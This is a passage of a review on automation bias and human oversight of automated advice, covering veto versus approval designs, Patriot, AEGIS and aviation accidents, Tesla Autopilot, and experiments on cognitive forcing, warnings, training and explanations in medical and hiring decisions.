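Workload can be an argument for either design. A veto design requires no action for good proposals, which saves controllers the most effort when traffic is heavy. Active acceptance requires an action for every proposal, so requests would pile up at the busiest times. But controllers are also most likely to miss a proposal at these times, and under a veto design any faulty proposal they miss takes effect.

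A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose ISA makes 1,000 proposals and the controller misses 20% of them.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Veto: wrong changes that take effect unseen | Active acceptance: good changes lost | Break-even ratio of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 198 | 99 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 4 |

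At an error rate of 1%, the veto does less harm overall unless a wrong change is more than 99 times as harmful as the loss of a good one. In general, the break-even ratio is (1 − e) ÷ e, where e is the share of proposals that are wrong. The share of proposals that the controller misses does not affect this ratio, provided it is the same in both designs. Active acceptance therefore makes most sense where errors are common or a single error is very serious.

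But the share of missed proposals may well differ between the designs. A request for approval could draw the controller's attention to a change, or controllers could learn to approve every request by reflex. The calculation also assumes that losing a good change always does the same harm, but the old sequence may have become dangerous. If a fast arrival has closed the gap, a controller who keeps to the old sequence could clear a departure into its path. Neither default is safe in that case, and the controller needs a signal that the sequence is unresolved.

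For some tasks, the person should leave control to the system. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual still instructs pilots to monitor the launch closely. This arrangement suits a brief manoeuvre that varies little, but it is a weaker guide to tasks in which the computer's assessment of the situation may be wrong.

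### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a first-hand account of how the Army came to depend on automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

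Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and radar tracks are more ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. During the Gulf War of the early 1990s, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which left too little time for people to control each step. According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident in the system after the war, then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training.

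During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet after the system classified it as an anti-radar missile. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

This safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten. The first launcher to become ready fired. The missile searched for a target that did not exist and hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

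The commanders had changed the default from firing to not firing, but a routine order to get ready could change it back. That order was harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it was equivalent to an order to fire. A design team could prevent this by requiring separate actions to ready a launcher and to permit an engagement, and by showing the current mode wherever someone gives either order. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

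Active acceptance may not have been enough to prevent such errors either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley puts more of the blame on automatic mode. According to both accounts, training and doctrine had taught crews to trust the system. Hawley says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

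After the F-18 shooting, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley says this effectively removed them from combat, because a ballistic missile can hit before permission is given. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay remained unknown. He also thinks a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who had to approve each launch, and he supports a high level of automation for that case. He objects to Patriot's automatic mode because it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence a decision.

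### AEGIS and the Vincennes

The US Navy's AEGIS air defence system has modes similar to Patriot's, including one in which it fires without human action. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy used this capability differently from the Army, whose 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On AEGIS ships, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction.

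Greater human involvement did not prevent the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and the decision to fire came only about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Kahn and colleagues treat the shooting as a case in which people relied too little on correct information, and they emphasise the crew's extreme stress.

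In *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024), Ding places more weight on the display. AEGIS showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast the altitude was changing. To tell whether the airliner was climbing, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times during a battle. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would have shown this directly. Another possible cause is that AEGIS reassigned the airliner's track number, so when the crew asked about the old number they received data on a US aircraft that was landing.

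If the display caused the mistake, the crew may not have understood the computer's information, and so may never have rejected it. In that case, more training in scepticism would not have helped.

The comparison between the two services is also imperfect. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the shooting, so it can't establish what the Vincennes crew had learned, and the Navy may have written its warnings partly in response to the shooting. The ships and the Patriot batteries faced different threats, 15 years apart. Still, the comparison shows that two organisations can give similar technology very different defaults, so a design team needs to know how its customer intends to use each mode.

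### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of passenger aircraft, disagree about whether the pilot or the software should have final authority. Airbus uses hard limits, so the software blocks commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits. Hard limits protect better against pilot error, while soft limits protect better against software error.

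Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. Their main example of failure is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to help prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change well, and investigators found that pilots did not react as the company had assumed when MCAS malfunctioned.

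Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew's responses put the aircraft into a stall. So many alerts sounded that the pilots had great difficulty working out what was happening. Years of reliable automation may also have left them with too little practice in flying by hand.

The MAX pilots had to deal with software that acted without their request, while the Air France crew suddenly had to take over from automation that had stopped working, so neither accident is a clear case of accepting wrong advice. Designers can learn from both that, during a handover, pilots need to know what the software is doing, what it has stopped doing and what they now have to do. Kahn and colleagues also cite the two manufacturers' popularity and safety records as proof that both philosophies are effective.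 However, they do not compare rates of reliance errors, so we can't tell from their evidence whether hard or soft limits produce fewer of them.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. If the driver does nothing, the car generally keeps going, so a distracted driver may get no sign of trouble until an emergency. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

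The US road safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role, and concluded that Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks. The update could also suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate.

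Kahn and colleagues use Tesla to illustrate how users contribute to automation bias, and they recommend standards for what users must understand. One of their own examples casts doubt on how much such standards would achieve. Shortly before the 2016 crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this was not a recommended use. Better instructions would hardly have helped him, since he already knew the rule, but a system that checked his attention might have.

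### When users join the project too late

Ding traces accidents to how the US military buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and operators test it near the end. If they discover that a display is confusing or a mode is dangerous, changing the design costs too much and takes too long. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because interfaces don't suit their users, developers fail to anticipate how people will use the system, and known hazards remain in the finished product.

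Jaffe recalls that the contractor developing AEGIS sent its software requirements to the Navy, which responded in a single meeting of a few hours. Ding cites a Patriot battery that failed in 1991 to intercept a missile, which killed 28 soldiers at a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew worse the longer it ran. Specialists had written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

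The Tornado shootdown fits the third. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot system could mistake aircraft for radar-attacking missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

The fourth accident Ding discusses is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen system let several stations take control of steering and thrust, and the crew became confused about who controlled what. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system. In a survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

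For contrast, Ding describes the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force team had developed it through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team used feedback from users to make several corrections within 12 hours.

Ding's argument supports involving users early, and Hawley reaches the same conclusion about Patriot. But the two are not independent, because Ding takes much of his Patriot evidence from Hawley. Ding acknowledges that the accidents have overlapping causes and that all his cases are American. The Kabul software succeeded in one 17-day operation, and a failure there would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch. A stronger test would compare accident rates across similar projects with early and late user involvement.

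### Why these cases can't give a rate

All these studies selected accidents and then looked for causes, so they can show how a default, a display or a training policy contributed to an accident, but not how often the same arrangement works. Crews who catch an error or correctly let the system act seldom become case studies.

Even the number of Patriot errors depends on the definition. Hawley counts two shootings of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, while Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12. Ding includes an incident in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft. We cannot tell from either count how many errors would have occurred if operators had had to approve every launch. To compare the two modes, researchers would need to know how many tracks the crews assessed in each, how many classifications were wrong, how many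 of those the crews caught, and how many real missiles got through because someone hesitated.

Hawley's account has an advantage over most explanations of accidents because he had warned of the problem in advance. In 1992 he wrote a paper, unpublished at the time, on the risks of automated air defence. After the 2003 shootings, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened, though Hawley is our only source for this conversation. He claims only that human-factors specialists are good at predicting what kind of error a design will produce, and says they are poor at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be.

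### Evidence without a recommendation

A designer can also leave out the recommendation. In "evaluative AI", the software presents evidence for and against several options, and the user chooses one. For a patient with poor kidney function, a prescribing aid might show that the standard dose suits the severity of the infection but that the latest kidney test result favours a lower one. The software would not propose a dose, so the doctor could not simply accept one.

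Holmberg and colleagues argue that this keeps people more involved than the usual approach, in which software makes a recommendation and then gives reasons for it. Users then start from the software's conclusion and work backwards to decide whether it makes sense. Asking them to judge first may engage them more, but they still have to reconcile their own reasoning with a separate analysis. Holmberg and colleagues also describe a "reflection machine", which asks users questions about their reasoning instead of supplying an answer.

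Their paper is a theoretical argument and includes no experiment. They acknowledge as a weakness that the software still produces the evidence without the user. If it omits the kidney result, the doctor may overlook it too, so omission errors remain possible. The order and number of the arguments could also steer users towards one option. The Vincennes crew had correct altitude data and still misread it under pressure, which suggests that evidence offers little protection if people can't interpret it quickly.

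Removing recommendations would also remove the benefit of good ones. In the trial by Tsai and colleagues, correct computer advice raised the share of ECGs that doctors read correctly by 15 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 9. If 9% of the advice were wrong, the net gain would be 0.91 × 15 − 0.09 × 9, or about 13 points. A display that showed only evidence would have to improve accuracy by about as much to be as useful, unless the errors it prevented were more harmful than the ones it allowed.

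A fair trial would give similar users the same cases with a recommendation, with evidence only, or with no aid. It would include cases in which the software was wrong, and would record decision times as well as errors. Holmberg and colleagues accept that high automation may be better when time is short or little is at stake. The HAIKU adviser on alternative airports is a compromise for urgent decisions. It offers up to three airports in under a minute, while a crew may need 12 to 15 minutes to find one. Pilots can question its reasons before they choose.

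## Making users think before they accept advice

Designers can keep a system's recommendation but change when users see it and what they must do first. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for interface features that make people think before they can see or accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", pauses in which they reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it. These methods act during the decision itself, whereas education comes beforehand. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite evidence that cognitive forcing improves diagnosis more than education does.

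### What the user meets

The prescribing aid from the invented example could use any of these designs.

| Design | What the doctor meets | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The doctor enters a dose, then sees the aid's dose and can change the entry | The doctor enters any number to make the advice appear |
| Waiting | The aid's dose appears after a delay | The doctor spends the delay on something else |
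| Asking | The aid's dose stays hidden until the doctor clicks a button | The doctor clicks at once, every time |
| Partial explanation | The screen shows the dose and a note that the kidneys clear this drug, but leaves the doctor to work out what follows | The doctor accepts the dose without completing the reasoning |
| Challenge question | The aid asks what would make this dose wrong for this patient | The doctor types the same reply every time |
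| Counter-evidence | The screen shows a kidney result that argues against the dose | Notices appear so often that the doctor stops reading them |

Having users decide before they see the advice has the clearest purpose, because it stops the advice from replacing their own search for evidence. Making them wait for the advice or ask for it only gives them an opportunity to think. A partial explanation leaves the user to supply the last step. It therefore suits people who know enough to do so, while a beginner might take the incomplete explanation as a sign that the aid has reasoned well.

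### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 199 of them. For each question, participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that contained less but tasted similar. They chose both from lists of about ten, so a random guess would identify the right ingredient about 10% of the time.

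The researchers simulated the AI, which let them decide when it would be wrong. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing one that contained little. Participants could compare its list of recognised ingredients with the photograph.

Participants answered one group of questions without AI. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was low. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image, or clicked a button to see it. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

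The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The middle column is an approximate calculation from the other two, based on the AI being right three-quarters of the time.

| Design | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Immediate advice | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, participants chose its ingredient 64% of the time with immediate advice and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing prevented about a quarter of the errors that came from following the AI. Most of the problem remained, since people with no AI did far better on the same questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is little help in choosing between them.

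Forcing also failed to improve accuracy across all the questions. The calculated figures suggest why. People gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lost about 5 when it was right, and it was right three times as often. The loss is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises total accuracy only when

19 × e > 5 × (1 − e)

where e is the share of advice that is wrong. The break-even point is about 21%. At the 9% error rate of the Kronoberg ECG software, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by about 3 points. A team might still want forcing at that rate if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, as it can with drug doses.

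The session took about 15 minutes, and nothing important depended on the answers. Buçinca and colleagues expect the results to generalise because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. But 15 minutes is too short to show whether people would get used to the forcing features and start responding to them without thinking.

### Friction and satisfaction

Participants rated each design on five-point scales. They found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also liked the forcing designs slightly less (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91), but both differences could be due to chance. They rated the two kinds of design as equally difficult.

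Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who rated trust and liking lower tended to perform better. This may be partly because people who enjoy hard thinking did better at the task and also disliked forcing more than others did. The averages alone show only a modest drop in satisfaction.

The conflict with ordinary usability work remains, because usability includes speed and satisfaction as well as accuracy. If the prescribing aid made doctors wait 30 seconds for each of 40 suggestions in a shift, they would lose 20 minutes, six times what the team's limit of five seconds per suggestion allows. If evaluators ran a usability test with only correct advice, they would count all 20 minutes as waste and recommend removing the delay. A test that included wrong doses could show whether the delay helps doctors catch them.

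Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to what works. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they had learned more from it, although they learned more from active teaching. But a team still has to consider what users like, because doctors who find the aid irritating may stop using it or work around the feature, and the hospital would lose the benefit of good advice.

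Having users decide before they see advice may be an exception to the trade-off. *Check the box!* describes a hiring experiment by Langer and colleagues (2021) in which some people saw an automated ranking of applicants before assessing the applicants themselves. These people were less satisfied with their decisions, and felt less capable, than those who assessed the applicants first. Professionals who value their own judgement may prefer a design that lets them use it before they see advice.

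### Differences between users

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They used four questions to measure "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys demanding thought, and split the participants at the median. They conclude that forcing mainly benefited the higher-scoring half, so it could widen the gap between users.

The evidence that forcing helps high scorers more is weaker than the conclusion suggests. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring half. The gains differed more for fully correct answers, which also required the best replacement. Their share rose from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the low-scoring half, where the change was not significant. But the researchers tested each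 half separately, and a significant result in only one half does not show that the two effects differ.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites the experiment as evidence that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to over-rely. But the half of participants with the higher need for cognition followed wrong advice more often. When advice was immediate, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower half. The lower half more often made a different mistake, perhaps because they paid less attention to both the AI and the meal.

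Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter forcing features to people who are less motivated to think hard, whose trust and liking did not fall when they used such features. An employer would struggle to do this fairly. Doctors might reasonably object to being given a slower screen because of their answers to four personality questions, and the experiment gives little reason to think the hospital would choose the right people.

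### Later evidence on deciding first

Research since 2021 does not show that changes to the interface reliably produce appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured it, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. The interventions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. The review covers many kinds of intervention, so these counts do not show how well cognitive forcing in particular works. Only two of the studies used people with relevant expertise, so the results are a weak basis for predicting what doctors or pilots would do.

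Twenty of the studies in the same review had participants work in steps, usually by giving an answer, seeing the advice, and then giving a final answer. The first answer lets researchers measure reliance, but having to give it is also a form of cognitive forcing. An experiment on another remedy may therefore have made everyone, including the comparison group, decide before seeing the advice. The remedy could then look less useful than it would in a product that shows its advice immediately, or the experiment could underestimate over-reliance in that product.

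Professionals who make a decision before seeing advice can still be misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a language model's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not remove the effect.

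The odds ratio of about 46 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800. An unchanged answer may also mean that a physician correctly ignored the model, or that the response didn't help. The study did not compare these physicians with others who saw the response first, so its results don't show how much worse they might have done without making an initial diagnosis.

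The opposite danger is that people become attached to their first answer. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, note that deciding first can reduce over-reliance but is also known to produce under-reliance. They propose an interface that helps users combine the two opinions. The user enters a hypothesis and an estimate of its probability. The interface then shows the system's suggestion and its reliability, and calculates a new probability with Bayes' rule:

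new probability = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the user's first estimate, r is the share of true cases that the system detects, and f is the share of false cases that it wrongly reports as true.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient has a disease. The system detects 90% of patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those who don't. If the system reports the disease, the probability rises to (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 50%. If the doctor had started at 50%, it would rise to 90%. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that over-reliance often resembles ignoring the user's initial estimate and treating the system's reliability as the answer. A slider for the initial estimate lets users see how much it affects the result.

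This is a proposal for a prototype, and its formula treats the user's estimate and the system's report as independent evidence, which they may not be. If both come from the same ECG trace, a misleading feature of the trace could both raise the doctor's estimate and cause the system's error, and the formula would count that feature twice. The interface would then show a precise number that overstates the strength of the evidence.

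### Reflection machines

Reflection machines can also prompt users to question a recommendation they have already seen. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a medical version, developed by Haselager and colleagues (2024), whose questions cover why the system made the recommendation, what else could explain the findings and which facts about the patient the system may have missed. It can also flag inconsistent data or an unusual patient. For the prescribing aid, a useful question might be "Which test result would make you choose a lower dose?" A doctor who had skipped the kidney result would have to look at it to answer.

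Asking users questions before they accept advice could help with both weak and strong automation bias. A question can prompt users to check evidence they skipped. If they have seen the evidence and still defer, having to explain why the system is more likely to be right might show them how little reason they have to defer.

One objection to reflection machines is that users could over-rely on their questions. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a reflection machine does not output facts, so it gives users less to defer to. This reply is convincing for open questions such as "What else could explain this?", but less so when the software points out inconsistent data or suggests a particular alternative, because the software can be wrong about both. Users might also assume that a case is straightforward if they get no difficult questions about it.

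They accept that reflection takes time, and do not recommend it for decisions that people must make in seconds. Military teams could instead use it while planning a mission. They also accept that people may learn to answer without thinking, as they can with checklists. To counter this, they suggest making follow-up questions unpredictable and responsive to what the user wrote, perhaps with a language model. Stock replies would then be harder to use, but each decision would take longer. They add that users and the model may adapt to each other until the conversation becomes superficial.

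The case for reflection machines is an argument about design. A trial would need a comparison in which users spend the same extra time without any questions. Otherwise, a team couldn't tell whether the questions helped or whether people just benefited from slowing down.

### Defeaters

A "defeater" gives the user a reason to doubt the recommendation. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) distinguish two types. An undercutting defeater challenges the basis of the advice, such as a notice that a patient's kidney result is a week old. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, such as a new result that favours a lower dose. Jovchevski and colleagues, who discuss this work, prefer rebutting defeaters for reducing automation bias because they show the user contrary evidence directly.

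If the software finds a kidney result that makes its recommended dose unsafe, it should usually recommend a different dose. Showing users a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the recommendation is wrong, is more useful when that evidence is ambiguous or comes from a source that was not used to make the recommendation. It can't help with an error that no part of the software detects.

Jovchevski and colleagues warn that too many defeaters could overload users or leave them to do all the judging themselves. Users may also begin to dismiss defeaters as a formality. A team therefore has to decide which cases warrant one.

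### Using friction only where it matters

Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving the most effective forcing features for the small share of cases in which they are likely to improve the decision. A system could choose these cases by its own uncertainty, the harm an error would cause, or the usual outcome when people handle that kind of case. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that adapting to each user's past behaviour generally requires a second model to predict what the user will do, which introduces its own errors.

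An invented example shows what a team could gain. A system gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 of them wrong. It marks 200 pieces as doubtful, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Friction adds 20 seconds to a decision. Users accept 64% of wrong advice without friction and 48% with it, as in the 2021 experiment.

| Where users meet friction | Extra time | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 minutes | 32 |
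| Every case | 333 minutes | 24 |
| Doubtful cases only | 67 minutes | 27 |
| Doubtful cases only, and users relax elsewhere | 67 minutes | 30 |

Adding friction only in doubtful cases prevents about 60% as many accepted errors as adding it everywhere, and takes a fifth of the time. If users come to see the absence of friction as a sign of safety and accept 80% of the wrong advice in unmarked cases, as in the last row, most of the benefit disappears. Above 88%, the design would do worse than no friction at all.

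Choosing cases by the system's uncertainty also misses the errors it makes with high confidence. The hospital could avoid this problem by choosing cases by possible harm instead. It could require doctors to decide before seeing the aid's advice for every high-risk drug, regardless of the aid's confidence, and show the advice immediately for other drugs. Doctors would know the rule in advance and would have less reason to take a missing prompt as assurance that the dose is right.

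Selective friction may also make users less likely to click through prompts without thinking, since they see them less often. The team should still watch for signs of clicking through, such as first answers that become quicker and less accurate over several months. It also needs to check that users aren't rejecting advice just to get past the prompt, which busy users have an incentive to do if they must explain agreement but not disagreement.

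### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Warnings are easier to implement than any of these designs and leave the interface as it is. *Check the box!*, a 2023 hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, tested two warnings. Its 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs. They had up to ten minutes per job to select the best five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

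The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three sets of written instructions. The first group received basic information about the dashboard. The second also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check the ratings. The third read that EU data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would later answer questions about their reasons.

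The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed profile pages, compared with 8 in the group given basic information. For the second job, the warned group spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the other group. The two groups differed significantly on four of 18 measures of checking.

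However, the warned group did not choose better applicants. They selected 4.39 of the best five for each job, while the group with basic information selected 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. But the warned group rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72, so a warning can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

There are two likely reasons why the extra checking made no difference. The task was easy. Every group chose more than four of the best five applicants, so there was little room to improve. The warning also didn't tell people where to look. For the second job, the significant increases in checking were all in the chatbot conversations, which did not reveal the dashboard's errors. An instruction to check for missing qualifications might have been more useful than one to check everything.

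The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices, although the group that received it reported feeling more responsible. By contrast, Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues in which people who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. The results may differ because everyone in the hiring experiment expected the researchers to judge them, whatever their instructions said. A legal notice may also be a weak substitute for having to explain a decision to someone who will question it.

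Users may also need more than an instruction to check advice. In Skitka and colleagues' other flight simulation, training about automation bias helped, and trained participants also did better than those who were only prompted to verify. In the hiring experiment, both warnings told people to check, but only the group that learned why the dashboard might be wrong checked more.

A team can also give a warning with each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six invented cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, the intervention combines the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal addresses a weakness of general warnings, which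 don't help users decide which answers to doubt. But because the intervention has two parts, comparing it with ordinary advice can't show which part caused any effect.

### Wrong advice for doctors with AI training

An earlier trial tested whether doctors with substantial AI training would still follow a language model's mistakes. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians took part after a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They assessed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

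The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning.

The result is a serious problem for any team that plans to rely on training. The twenty-hour course was not enough to protect these physicians, though it was far longer than most hospitals could give their staff for one tool. The physicians were also free to ignore the model and had to choose to consult it, which resembles the "asking" form of cognitive forcing, but this was not enough either.

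The trial can't show that the course was useless, because every physician had taken it and untrained physicians might have done worse. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to assign only some physicians to the course, then give all of them the same wrong advice.

The comparison also combines two effects, because physicians given flawed suggestions lost the help of correct ones and may also have abandoned right answers of their own. A third group without access to ChatGPT would have separated these effects. In Tsai's ECG trial, residents were 20 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 9 points less accurate than with no advice.

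### Being told about errors and experiencing them

Experiencing a system's errors seems to change behaviour more than hearing about them. *Check the box!* cites several experiments by Bahner, Manzey and colleagues in which people learned to operate a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who encountered errors by the aid during training later relied on it less and checked it more. These experiments used a different task from the hiring study, so we can't tell from them how much more effective experiencing errors would have been there.

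Experiencing an error is likely to teach users more than a warning does. Users who read that "errors may occur" do not learn how often they occur, what they look like or how to catch them. Someone who has accepted a wrong dose in a simulation, and then seen the kidney result that contradicted it, has learned all of this for at least one kind of error. The experience also corrects the belief that they would have noticed the error.

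Training can combine warnings about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. This format lets students apply the warnings while they still remember them.

Experience can also make people too suspicious of a system's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it performed better than they did. A short course is especially likely to mislead trainees about how often the system is wrong. If half of the 20 suggestions in a session are wrong, trainees may think the system is usually wrong half the time. The instructor should tell them the real error rate and include cases in which rejecting the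 advice would have harmed the patient.

The effect of seeing errors in training may also fade, because months of good advice can lead users to believe that those errors were unusual or that the developers have corrected them. *Check the box!* therefore suggests giving users regular reminders, programming deliberate errors into the working system, and pointing out the ones they miss.

Deliberate errors would be dangerous in a hospital's live prescribing aid. The software would have to intercept every planted dose that a doctor accepted, and a single failure could injure a patient. Doctors who knew about the practice might also waste time wondering whether an unusual but correct suggestion was a test. Repeating the exercise with invented patients every few months would avoid both problems, although doctors may check more carefully in an exercise than on a busy ward.

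## Explanations, confidence displays and independent evidence

A doctor who stops to think about a suggested dose still needs something to check it against. Designers have mostly tried to provide this by explaining how the system produced its suggestion. They can also show the system's confidence level or evidence from outside the system.

### Why a good reason can mislead

People who see only a recommendation have little to judge it by. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) names accuracy figures and the user's own expertise. An accuracy figure is the same for every case, and people often turn to a system because their own expertise isn't enough. Researchers hoped that explanations would add information about the case at hand, so that users could recognise a bad recommendation from the bad reason given for it.

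Many explanations show how much each input contributed to the output. The prescribing aid, for example, might display a bar chart in which the severity of the infection and the patient's weight both support the standard dose. A doctor may find these sensible reasons reassuring, but they don't show whether the patient's kidneys can clear the drug.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this kind of advice "plausible but wrong". Explanations sometimes expose a mistake. If software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt it, but Fok and Weld think such obvious clues are rare. A system can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and users who therefore reject the answer make a new error.

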